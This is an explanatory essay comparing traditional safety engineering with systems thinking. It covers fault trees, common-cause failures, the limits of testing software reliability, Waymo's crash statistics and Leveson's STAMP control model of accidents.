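# Traditional safety engineering and systems thinking compared

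## What separates traditional safety engineering from systems thinking?

Safety engineering aims to prevent deaths, injuries and serious damage from the things people build and run. Its traditional form developed in the weapons programmes, chemical works and nuclear plants of the mid-twentieth century. Engineers write down what a system must do, check that it does so, and use analysis and tests to estimate how often it will fail. Systems thinking is a looser name for several disciplines whose members study the same machines together with the people who operate them, the companies that pay for them and the authorities that inspect them. They look especially at what people do after someone adds a safeguard, meaning any device, rule or check intended to prevent an accident or reduce its harm.

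Traditional safety engineering and systems thinking share much of their vocabulary, and some of the disagreement between them comes from using it differently. A chemical reactor vessel with a relief valve can serve as an example.

A *loss*, or accident, is an outcome that the people concerned want to prevent, such as an explosion that kills a worker. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. For example, pressure above a vessel's limit is a hazard, though it may cause no harm if it drops in time. A *failure* occurs when a component does not meet its specification, such as when a valve specified to open at 10 bar stays shut at that pressure. *Reliability* is the probability that a component or system meets its specification for a given time under given conditions, such as one year in clean gas. *Safety* is freedom from losses, and it is a property of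 the whole plant in its setting.

Whether something has failed depends on what someone specified it should do. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they did everything their designers required, even though that was not enough to prevent the collision.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, for example by putting a valve on a bench and raising the pressure to 10 bar. *Validation* means checking that the specification describes the system people need, such as whether 10 bar is the right figure for the vessel and the reaction inside it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, that engineers mostly apply both checks to components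 under assumed conditions. Neither check generally shows how the assembled system will behave in use. They think AI developers repeat this mistake when they treat a model's benchmark score as evidence that a deployed system is safe.

A *sociotechnical system* is technology plus the people, organisations and rules that build, run and oversee it. Here it includes the valve, the fitter who services it, the manager who sets the servicing budget and the inspector who reads the records. Such systems contain *feedback loops*, in which a change has effects that either strengthen it (a reinforcing loop) or counteract it (a balancing loop). A controller that cuts the heating when pressure rises creates a balancing loop. The workshop may have a reinforcing loop, in which breakdowns take fitters away from routine servicing and the missed servicing causes more breakdowns, which take up still more of the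 fitters' time.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability and safety are different properties, though everyday speech treats them as the same. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood, so it is reliable but unsafe. A railway signal that turns red whenever it loses power, a design engineers call fail-safe, can be safe even when it is unreliable. A loose connection may stop trains every day for no reason, but the passengers arrive late and unhurt, at least while drivers still trust the signal.

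The same goes for people. An operator who departs from the written procedure is unreliable by definition, but sometimes the departure prevents an accident. In the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, one of the operators' major mistakes was following the procedures the utility had given them.

Engineers sometimes have to trade reliability against safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure inside is higher and the damage is worse. The most effective protections against accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon also make the weapon less likely to detonate when intended.

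Leveson draws the general lesson with a gun. Fired in an empty desert or in a crowded shopping centre, it is equally reliable, and only the desert is safe. An engineer can measure the reliability of a valve on a bench but cannot call the valve safe without knowing the plant around it. Safety is in this sense an *emergent* property, one that arises from how the parts interact and that no part has by itself. (She concedes in a footnote that heat or magnetic interference can change a part's reliability too, so the line is not perfectly clean.)

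People disagree about how much engineers can improve safety by improving reliability, though they rarely dispute the definitions themselves. The disagreement comes down to what causes accidents, how to understand human operators, and whether risk stays constant.

### What causes accidents

Traditional safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of failures that starts when a part breaks or a person errs and ends in a loss. For example, a DC-10 airliner's cargo door fails, so the cabin floor collapses, which breaks the hydraulic lines and causes the aircraft to crash. If accidents happen this way, engineers should make parts stronger, duplicate them, and put barriers between one failure and the next.

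Systems researchers accept that some accidents happen this way, but add that others happen even though every part does its job. Leveson's slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* describe one of the milder cases. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices disabled rental cars parked on a ferry because the ferry moved them with their engines off. When the ferry reached port, the cars could not be driven away, even though no device had failed.

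A more serious example from her book involves both explanations. An Air Force system had a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a second valve as a backup. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and the panel lights showed it open although it was shut. The indicator circuit detected electrical power at the valve, not the valve's position. The operator saw no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but the analysts had overlooked the wiring. A part did fail, but the explosion also resulted from a design error that nobody could have expressed as a failure rate.

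Traditional analysts divide a machine into components and its behaviour into events, study each one, and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same alone as they do together and no feedback loops connect them. Leveson uses a scheme from the systems theorist Gerald Weinberg to explain when these conditions hold. They hold in much of structural mechanics. They don't hold for a gas, but its molecules are so numerous and random that analysts can use averages instead. She argues that software-heavy machines and human organisations have too many interactions to study part by part and too much structure to average. How much of a given plant belongs in that last group has to be investigated. Many pipes and valves behave much the same on a test bench as in service, so engineers can learn a great deal by testing them individually.

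### What people are

In a traditional risk calculation, an operator may appear as one more component, with an error rate just as a pump has a failure rate. The remedies that follow from this view are training, stricter procedures and discipline. Systems researchers see people as agents who respond to their surroundings, including the safeguards.

American railways provide an early test. From 1888 to 1894, accidents while coupling wagons killed 16,000 workers and crippled 170,000. Managers blamed carelessness and said they could only tell the men to be more careful. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, and in June 1896 *Scientific American* reported that the death rate had fallen by 35 per cent. Leveson uses the story to show that changing the workplace improves safety more than blaming the worker. The drop in deaths supports her, though a before-and-after figure doesn't account for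 whatever else changed in those years. However, the remedy was better hardware, which is a traditional engineering solution.

Field studies in nuclear power stations, where rules are very strict, have repeatedly found operators modifying their written instructions, usually for sensible reasons of workload and time. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who spent many years on nuclear plant safety, found that people compensated for local safety improvements in ways nobody had predicted. If he is right, an error rate that analysts measured before a change may not hold after it.

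Safety researchers disagree about how many engineers think of people as parts. Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, wrote in 2014 that engineers see humans as components whose successes and failures can be described like those of equipment. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls this a straw man and asks for citations, which is hard to reconcile with her own 2011 book's complaint about engineers' "tendency to equate people with machines". Practice probably varies. Some analysts do assign people a failure probability, but many designers, as Leveson also notes, rely on operators to notice and correct whatever the machine gets wrong, which they would not expect of a component.

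### Whether risk holds still

Traditional analysts usually express risk as the probability of an unwanted event combined with its severity. They calculate it from the design and from records of past failures, then compare it with a limit. They recognize that risk can change as parts age, and they can recalculate it, but each figure describes the plant as the analyst knew it.

In 2014 a reactor exploded during a restart at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators had warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that earlier tests had shown not to react with the catalyst inside. Leveson recounts in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the catalyst's composition changed over time and nobody repeated the tests. Designers and operators continued to believe that a runaway reaction was impossible. A risk estimate based on the original tests could have been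 right when it was made and badly wrong by 2014.

Following Rasmussen, Leveson holds that systems normally drift toward unsafe operation, because people under pressure to save time and money keep making small changes that each look reasonable. She therefore leaves probability out of her definition of risk and defines it by how well a system's controls keep its behaviour within safe limits. A regulator can compare two designs using probabilities, but comparing them by strength of control is harder because it has no agreed unit.

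### How the two traditions grew

Early aircraft designers worked partly by trial and error, flying a plane until something went wrong, then repairing it and flying it again. This approach, known in aviation as *fly-fix-fly*, was no use for nuclear weapons or space travel, where, as *The History of System Safety* puts it, systems "had to be first-time safe". In 1949 the American military issued a procedure for failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers trace what would happen if each part of a design failed. In 1962 H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree for the Minuteman missile's launch controls. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an unwanted event. Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP, a team review of possible deviations in flow, temperature or pressure, which chemical firms widely adopted in the 1970s.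 In 1975 an American government study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the probabilities of accidents in nuclear power stations.

The systems tradition has more scattered origins. During the Second World War, psychologists found that bomber pilots were retracting the landing gear by mistake because its switch looked and felt like the one for the flaps. Such work became ergonomics, which studies and designs how people interact with the rest of a system. In the late 1950s, Jay Forrester at MIT began simulating how delays and feedback loops made a factory's orders and workforce fluctuate, and called the method system dynamics. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in some technologies. In the 1990s, Jens Rasmussen (not the Norman Rasmussen of the reactor study) described how competitive pressure gradually moves organisations towards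 the limits of safe operation. Leveson built on his work in the 2000s with STAMP, her model of accidents as the result of inadequate control.

### Disagreements among the systems approaches

Systems thinkers use different methods and disagree about the remedy. Ergonomists run experiments with operators at controls, system dynamicists write equations, sociologists read memos and interview staff, and engineers who use STAMP draw diagrams of who controls what.

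In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticise both Perrow's theory and the research on "high reliability organizations", which are dangerous workplaces with few accidents. One criticism is that this work confuses reliability with safety. The clearest example is the aircraft carrier, where the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may call off a landing. Some researchers concluded that safety comes from trusting the judgement of people on the spot. Leveson replies that the sailor can only call off a landing, which is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, because they lacked information about the whole airport that good judgement could not supply.

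The split is deeper with resilience engineering. According to the blog post *safe by design* (2020), Leveson thinks that depending on operators to adapt is dangerous and a sign that the designers have not finished their work. Resilience engineers think it is inevitable, because every design is incomplete and somebody has to fill the gaps. On this question, Leveson is closer to traditional engineers than to other systems thinkers.

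### A difference of degree

The border between the two traditions is also blurred on the systems side. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people, and it attributed most of the accidents to pilots. Its new liquid-fuelled missiles were also exploding in those years, and they had no pilots. The Air Force began to treat safety as a property of the whole system, and this approach grew into a discipline called System Safety. Its engineers used fault trees from early on, a method that came from another Air Force missile programme, the solid-fuelled Minuteman.

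Leveson regards her own work as a continuation of System Safety. She also insists in *Safety III* that there is no single traditional approach, since aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry each developed their own. "Traditional" is therefore a label of convenience, even when she uses it. In her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), she tried to identify which approaches suit which kinds of industry. Her 2026 paper says that the new approach extends the old assumptions rather than discarding them, so engineers must still control component failures, along with much else. She credits HAZOP with looking beyond failures to deviations.

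The programme she cites as a model also combines the two approaches. The US Navy set up SUBSAFE after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Its inspectors use traditional verification: they certify each critical welding procedure and each welder who uses it, and they test components, then assemblies, then the finished boat. But the Navy bars probabilistic risk assessment from the certification because, in its view, the numbers usually can't be verified. It also requires crews and shipyards to maintain the certificate throughout the submarine's service, and since 1986 its auditors have examined headquarters as well as the ships.

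## How do specification, verification and testing produce a failure probability?

The US Navy excludes failure probabilities from SUBSAFE, but aircraft makers, nuclear utilities and many chemical firms rely on them. To see how their engineers arrive at these probabilities, suppose the contents of a reactor vessel overheat whenever normal cooling stops, so the designers add an emergency cooling system with two pumps. Either pump can provide enough cooling alone.

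### Requirements, hazards and targets

The engineers begin with requirements, such as "when the temperature passes 180 °C, deliver at least 40 litres of water a second within 30 seconds". Testers can then measure whether a pump meets the requirement. A pump that delivers 35 litres a second has failed, even if that would have been enough to save the vessel.

Next the analysts look for ways the plant could become dangerous. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the parts list and write down how each part could fail, how that would affect the parts around it and the whole plant, how bad the effects would be, and whether anyone would notice. A pump, for example, may refuse to start, stop after ten minutes, or leak. FMEA is thorough about single failures but weak on combinations of failures, because the analysts consider one part at a time.

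HAZOP starts from the process instead. A team that usually includes people who run the plant takes each pipe and vessel in turn and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to its flow, temperature or pressure. "Reverse flow" in the cooling line prompts someone to ask whether hot reactor contents could run back through an idle pump. No part has to break for that to happen, so HAZOP can find hazards that FMEA misses. (A later section compares it with Leveson's method, STPA.)

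Aviation regulators decide how rare a failure must be by its severity. The maximum probability per flight hour is 10⁻⁵ for a "major" failure condition, 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one, and 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) for a "catastrophic" one, which would typically destroy the aircraft. Regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ from a rough calculation. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to failures of aircraft systems. They then divided by a hundred, assuming that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system meeting this target has about a one in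 ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. They don't consider the requirement unreasonable, because an aircraft has many such systems.

Industrial plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for equipment that acts only in an emergency and another for equipment that works continuously.

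| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Emergency cooling acts on demand. In this example, the plant's owner wants it to fail no more than once in 100,000 demands, a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand.

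### Working a fault tree

To find out whether two pumps meet the target, an analyst draws a fault tree. The unwanted event, "no emergency cooling", goes at the top. An AND gate goes below it, because cooling is lost only if pumps A and B both fail. Each pump has an OR gate below it, because any of several faults will stop the pump. Suppose that in 10,000 demands the motor fails to start 4 times, the circuit breaker fails 3 times and the outlet valve sticks 3 times.

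For an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities, which gives each pump a failure probability of 10 in 10,000, or 10⁻³. (Adding double-counts the cases in which two faults coincide, but the error is negligible with numbers this small.) For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, ten times better than the target.

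The analyst also lists the *minimal cut sets*, which are combinations of failures just enough to cause the top event. There are nine here, each pairing one of pump A's three faults with one of pump B's. Cut sets with the fewest failures deserve the most attention. If both pumps drew their water through one shared valve, its failure would be a cut set by itself. Even if the valve stuck only once in 10,000 demands, it would contribute a hundred times as much risk as all nine pairs together.

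Pumps can also share something that does not appear on the drawing. The same fitter may reassemble both of them wrongly, or both may contain bearings from one bad batch. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to include it is the *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that disable its twin as well. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, the calculation becomes:

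- both pumps fail from a shared cause: 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵
- both fail separately: (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 0.09 × 10⁻⁵
- total: about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 50 times worse than the first answer, and the system now misses its target by a factor of five, even though neither pump has changed.

A third identical pump would hardly help. It would reduce the contribution from separate failures to almost nothing, but under the beta-factor model the shared cause stops all three pumps, so the total stays at about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Extra equipment can even make matters worse, as a later section shows. Replacing one pump with a diesel pump of a different make would be better, but if that reduced the beta factor to 1 per cent, the failure probability would still be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, just over the limit. The result depends on the beta factor, which analysts usually have to estimate from sparse records, checklists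 and judgement.

In May 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar, and every engine lost its oil on a flight from Miami. The crew shut one engine down, and the other two stopped. The aircraft glided until the crew restarted the first engine and returned to Miami. Anyone who had multiplied the three engine failure rates together would have ruled this out, because that calculation assumes the engines fail independently.

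A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes, while an *event tree* works forwards from an initial upset and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Suppose normal cooling stops once in ten years. The emergency pumps then both fail with probability 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, so normal and emergency cooling are both lost 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. An operator can still save the vessel by opening a valve to the fire main, so the calculation also needs the probability that the operator fails to do this. If that probability is one in ten, the plant overheats 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ times a year, or about once in two million years.

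### How a person gets an error probability

The first widely used source of human error probabilities was THERP, the technique for human error-rate prediction, which Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia Laboratories developed for the American nuclear regulator. The analyst divides a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or choosing a switch, and looks up a basic error probability for each in a handbook, which draws on both plant data and expert opinion. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for stress, experience or a confusing control panel, arranges the steps in an event tree, and allows for the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time.

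One THERP analysis dealt with workers who had to connect emergency ventilation to waste tanks after an earthquake. The analysts assigned a probability of 0.003 that the first maintenance worker would connect it wrongly, and 0.5 that the second would miss the mistake. Together, these give a probability of 1,500 in a million that the mistake is made and missed. The probability would be 9 in a million if the second worker's lapse were as rare as the first's and independent of it.

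The 0.5 comes from how THERP handles dependence between people. If the analyst judges two workers highly dependent, the second one's error probability, given that the first has erred, is (1 + *p*)/2, where *p* is the probability if they were independent. For any small *p* this is close to one half. Two colleagues who trust each other can fail together, as can two pumps with bearings from the same batch, and the method allows for this.

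Analysts using THERP on the same task have sometimes reached very different results, so its figures are much softer than those for pumps.

### Verification, and the exemption for software

For a pump, engineers can back up verification with statistics, because the maker may have records of thousands of similar pumps in service. Engineers have much less data of this kind for software. Software doesn't wear out, and Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. It still appears to fail at random, because its inputs arrive at random from the outside world and some of them trigger a fault. Its failure rate therefore depends on where and how people use it.

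Littlewood and Strigini point out that civil aviation excludes software faults from its required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Developers instead follow a prescribed process, which becomes stricter as the consequences of a fault become worse. At the strictest level, they must test every condition in every decision the program makes and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This is expensive, and its effect on the failure rate is hard to establish.

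Littlewood and Strigini show that a good process justifies only modest confidence in a program's reliability. Suppose a company has used the same method on *n* programs, all of which turned out to be reliable enough, and that we know nothing else about the method. The probability that the next program will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target, far higher than one in a billion.

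Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal specification for every possible input. However, the proof may contain a mistake, and it only covers the world as the specification describes it. If the specification gives the wrong temperature for starting the pumps, a program proven to match it will start them at the wrong temperature every time.

Some engineers think their colleagues have given up too easily on quantifying software reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that failure probabilities help to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that engineers can obtain them in at least one meaningful case. He accepts that this will not be practical for every system, and therefore doubts that standards will require it. He worries that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities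 to reduce risk where they could have measured it. How often they could measure it depends on how rare a failure they are trying to rule out.

### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it. The probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below *p* has to make the run long enough that a system with probability *p* would get through it less than 5 per cent of the time:

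(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands therefore takes about 3,000 successful trials, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A team with a good simulator can run that many trials for a shutdown system. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. If the system fails once during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. If the engineers then change the program to fix the fault, they are strictly speaking testing a new program.

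Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They note that developers of such expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

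Testing faster than real time works better, but only for systems that rarely receive input. If a computer received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall to about 16 months. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so its testers have no idle time to skip. Ashmore's position is therefore compatible with Butler and Finelli's. Testing may be able to measure the failure probability of an emergency system with a modest target, even though it can't do so for an aircraft's flight controls.

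Another way to estimate a failure probability is to measure how a program improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. After six repairs, one program's failure probability had fallen from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and it would take about 340,000 years for the 23rd to cause a failure. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

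They also express the problem as betting odds. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. An engineer who wants to claim a million hours after testing for 1,000 must more or less have believed in the million before starting. The engineer may have good reasons for this belief, but they have to come from something other than the test.

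According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, while another part acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Why three programs are not like three pumps

If one program cannot be tested to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, a system of three programs that vote might reach it. Separate teams write the programs from the same specification, and the computer uses the majority output. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, if each version fails on one input in a million and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of failing in an hour. Without independence, the probability for the same three versions could be anywhere between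 0 and about 10⁻², a range too wide for the calculation to be of practical use.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s by running a million inputs through 27 versions of one program. On average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and they rejected the assumption at the 99 per cent confidence level. Other experiments confirmed this. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one team's version fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so another team's version is more likely to fail on it too. They add that using several versions does improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

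Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can only refute independence in fairly unreliable programs, because reliable ones don't fail often enough to produce data. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for a hundred years and would most likely never see the versions fail together. The real failure probability would be more than 300 times higher than the 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour they would calculate by assuming independence and multiplying the individual probabilities.

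### Driverless cars and 270 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the 3/*p* rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and, if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, 8.8 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2016. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before they released them.

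Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. But Waymo drove most of those miles carrying paying passengers, so the evidence that might have justified releasing the cars came only after their release.

The evidence for injuries is strong. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 82 per cent fewer. This implies roughly 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected for human drivers, a difference far too large to be luck. Waymo estimates a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse. Kalra and Paddock had already calculated that a few million miles would be enough to compare injuries, which are some 70 times as common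 as deaths.

For deaths alone, 270 million miles is still a marginal distance for showing that a fleet is safer than the national average. At the 2013 national rate, a fleet would have about three deaths over that distance on average, with a 5 per cent chance of none and a 21 per cent chance of at most one. A fleet with one death would have to drive about 435 million miles before its record showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was below the national rate.

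It is also not always obvious which deaths to count. Police told CBS News that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The crash happened after Waymo's data ended and outside the five metropolitan areas in its analysis. But when expected deaths are in single figures, including or excluding one such case can change the conclusion.

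The cars also have to be compared with the right human drivers. Waymo's benchmarks are for surface streets, which is fairer than using a national average that includes motorways and country roads. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer-reviewed, but that analysts note the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on an unmapped mountain road in snow.

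The RAND calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strigini notes this while defending the calculation, as quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Waymo has added cities and is preparing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Its figures are an average over what it has operated so far, and the next version may be better or worse.

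Finally, crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that has not yet caused a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles in all passed the bus, so human drivers did it too, and nobody crashed. Waymo had already issued a software fix for this behaviour. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the federal road safety agency found that most of the reported incidents happened after the company said the fix was fully in place.

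Waymo itself calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether a new system is ready for the road.

### What the method has got right

The calculations are still useful, and the best evidence for this comes from nuclear power. Before 1975, designers and regulators concentrated on one accident, the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. Norman Rasmussen's team built fault and event trees for whole reactors and found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Four years later at Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. Reviewers had by then criticised the study for understating the uncertainty in its probabilities, but its ranking of the dangers held up better than its absolute numbers.

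An early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a poor chance of bringing astronauts home that NASA turned away from numerical risk analysis and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. It returned to numerical analysis after losing the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Aviation engineers check whether failures are really independent. They examine each compartment of an aircraft for a burst pipe or a loss of cooling air that could disable everything inside it. They trace where fragments of a broken engine might fly, and look for a faulty batch of parts that could affect all the flight computers. The rate of fatal airline accidents per flight has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the 1960s. Better training, air traffic control and accident investigation contributed too, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to fault trees, but they very likely helped.

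Some complex systems have reached extreme levels of reliability that nobody can demonstrate in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew how reliable the switches were because a great many had been in service for a long time.

### The safety case and the four assumptions

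Engineers bring all this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, and AI developers have begun to use them too. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "emergency cooling fails no more than once in 100,000 demands". Narrower claims about the pumps, the software and the operators support it, and each one rests on evidence such as a fault tree, a test report or a maintenance record. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says the claims must be explicit because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

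An explicit claim can still be wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, regard some uncertainty as inevitable and expect expert judgement to keep a role in arguments about dependability. Even a small doubt can greatly raise the failure probability. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and can say nothing about the other 1 per cent. In the worst case, the system fails every time if the expert is wrong, so the overall probability of failure could be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵, or just over 1 per cent. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken, so making the pumps ten times more reliable would not noticeably reduce it.

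A calculated failure probability is therefore a conditional statement. For it to be a good estimate of how often people will come to harm, four assumptions have to hold:

1. The specification covers the hazards. If 40 litres a second is too little for the reaction inside the vessel, the cooling system can meet every requirement while the vessel explodes.
2. The engineers know how failures depend on each other. In the example, a shared cause behind one pump failure in twenty made the result 50 times worse.
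3. People act the same after a safeguard is added. If the plant adds an automatic temperature alarm and operators leave the watching to it, their old error rate is no guide.
4. The conditions of use stay those that the engineers analysed and tested. A new catalyst, a new city or a new software version can make the old evidence irrelevant without anyone noticing.

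## How can an accident happen when no part has failed?

A calculated failure probability includes only departures from the specification. The first of the four assumptions, that the specification covers the hazards, needs separate evidence.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, as an example of a missing requirement. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensitive sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this noise, but nobody put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the processor's workload. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above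 the surface. Investigators had to infer all this because the lander sent no data during its descent. If they were right, the legs, sensors, software and engines all met their specifications.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson designed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to cover accidents like this as well as those that begin with a broken part. It starts from *safety constraints*, which state what a system must or must not do, such as "the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground". A *controller*, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, enforces each constraint.

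The controller issues *control actions*, such as "shut down the engines", to the process it controls. Sensors or reports provide *feedback* about what the process is doing. The controller uses this feedback to update its *process model*, which is its representation of the process's current state, and chooses its next action based on that model. In a program, the process model may be a few stored values. In a person, it is usually called a mental model. The lander's process model was wrong because it recorded a landing that had not happened.

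A process model can be wrong from the start because of poor training or programming, or become wrong because feedback is false, late or missing. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz in which pilots kept breaking pedals that did not break in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator did not show this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Adding the missing movement to the software was a better solution than fitting stronger pedals, though those might have lasted longer.

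Two controllers can also have wrong process models at once. Airliners slow down after landing by reversing their engines' thrust, which is dangerous in the air, so software blocks it until sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. When a Tupolev landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the switches that detect weight on the wheels from activating, so the software still treated the aircraft as airborne. The pilots assumed that the reversers would open as usual and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

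Most controllers have other controllers above them. In a chemical plant, operators control the process, and managers control the operators' work through training, instructions and staffing. Head office sets standards and budgets for the managers, and a regulator inspects the company. Reports, audits and accident investigations give the higher levels feedback. People at every level can have a wrong mental model. For example, a manager may believe that the operators know how to restart a reactor when they have never done it.

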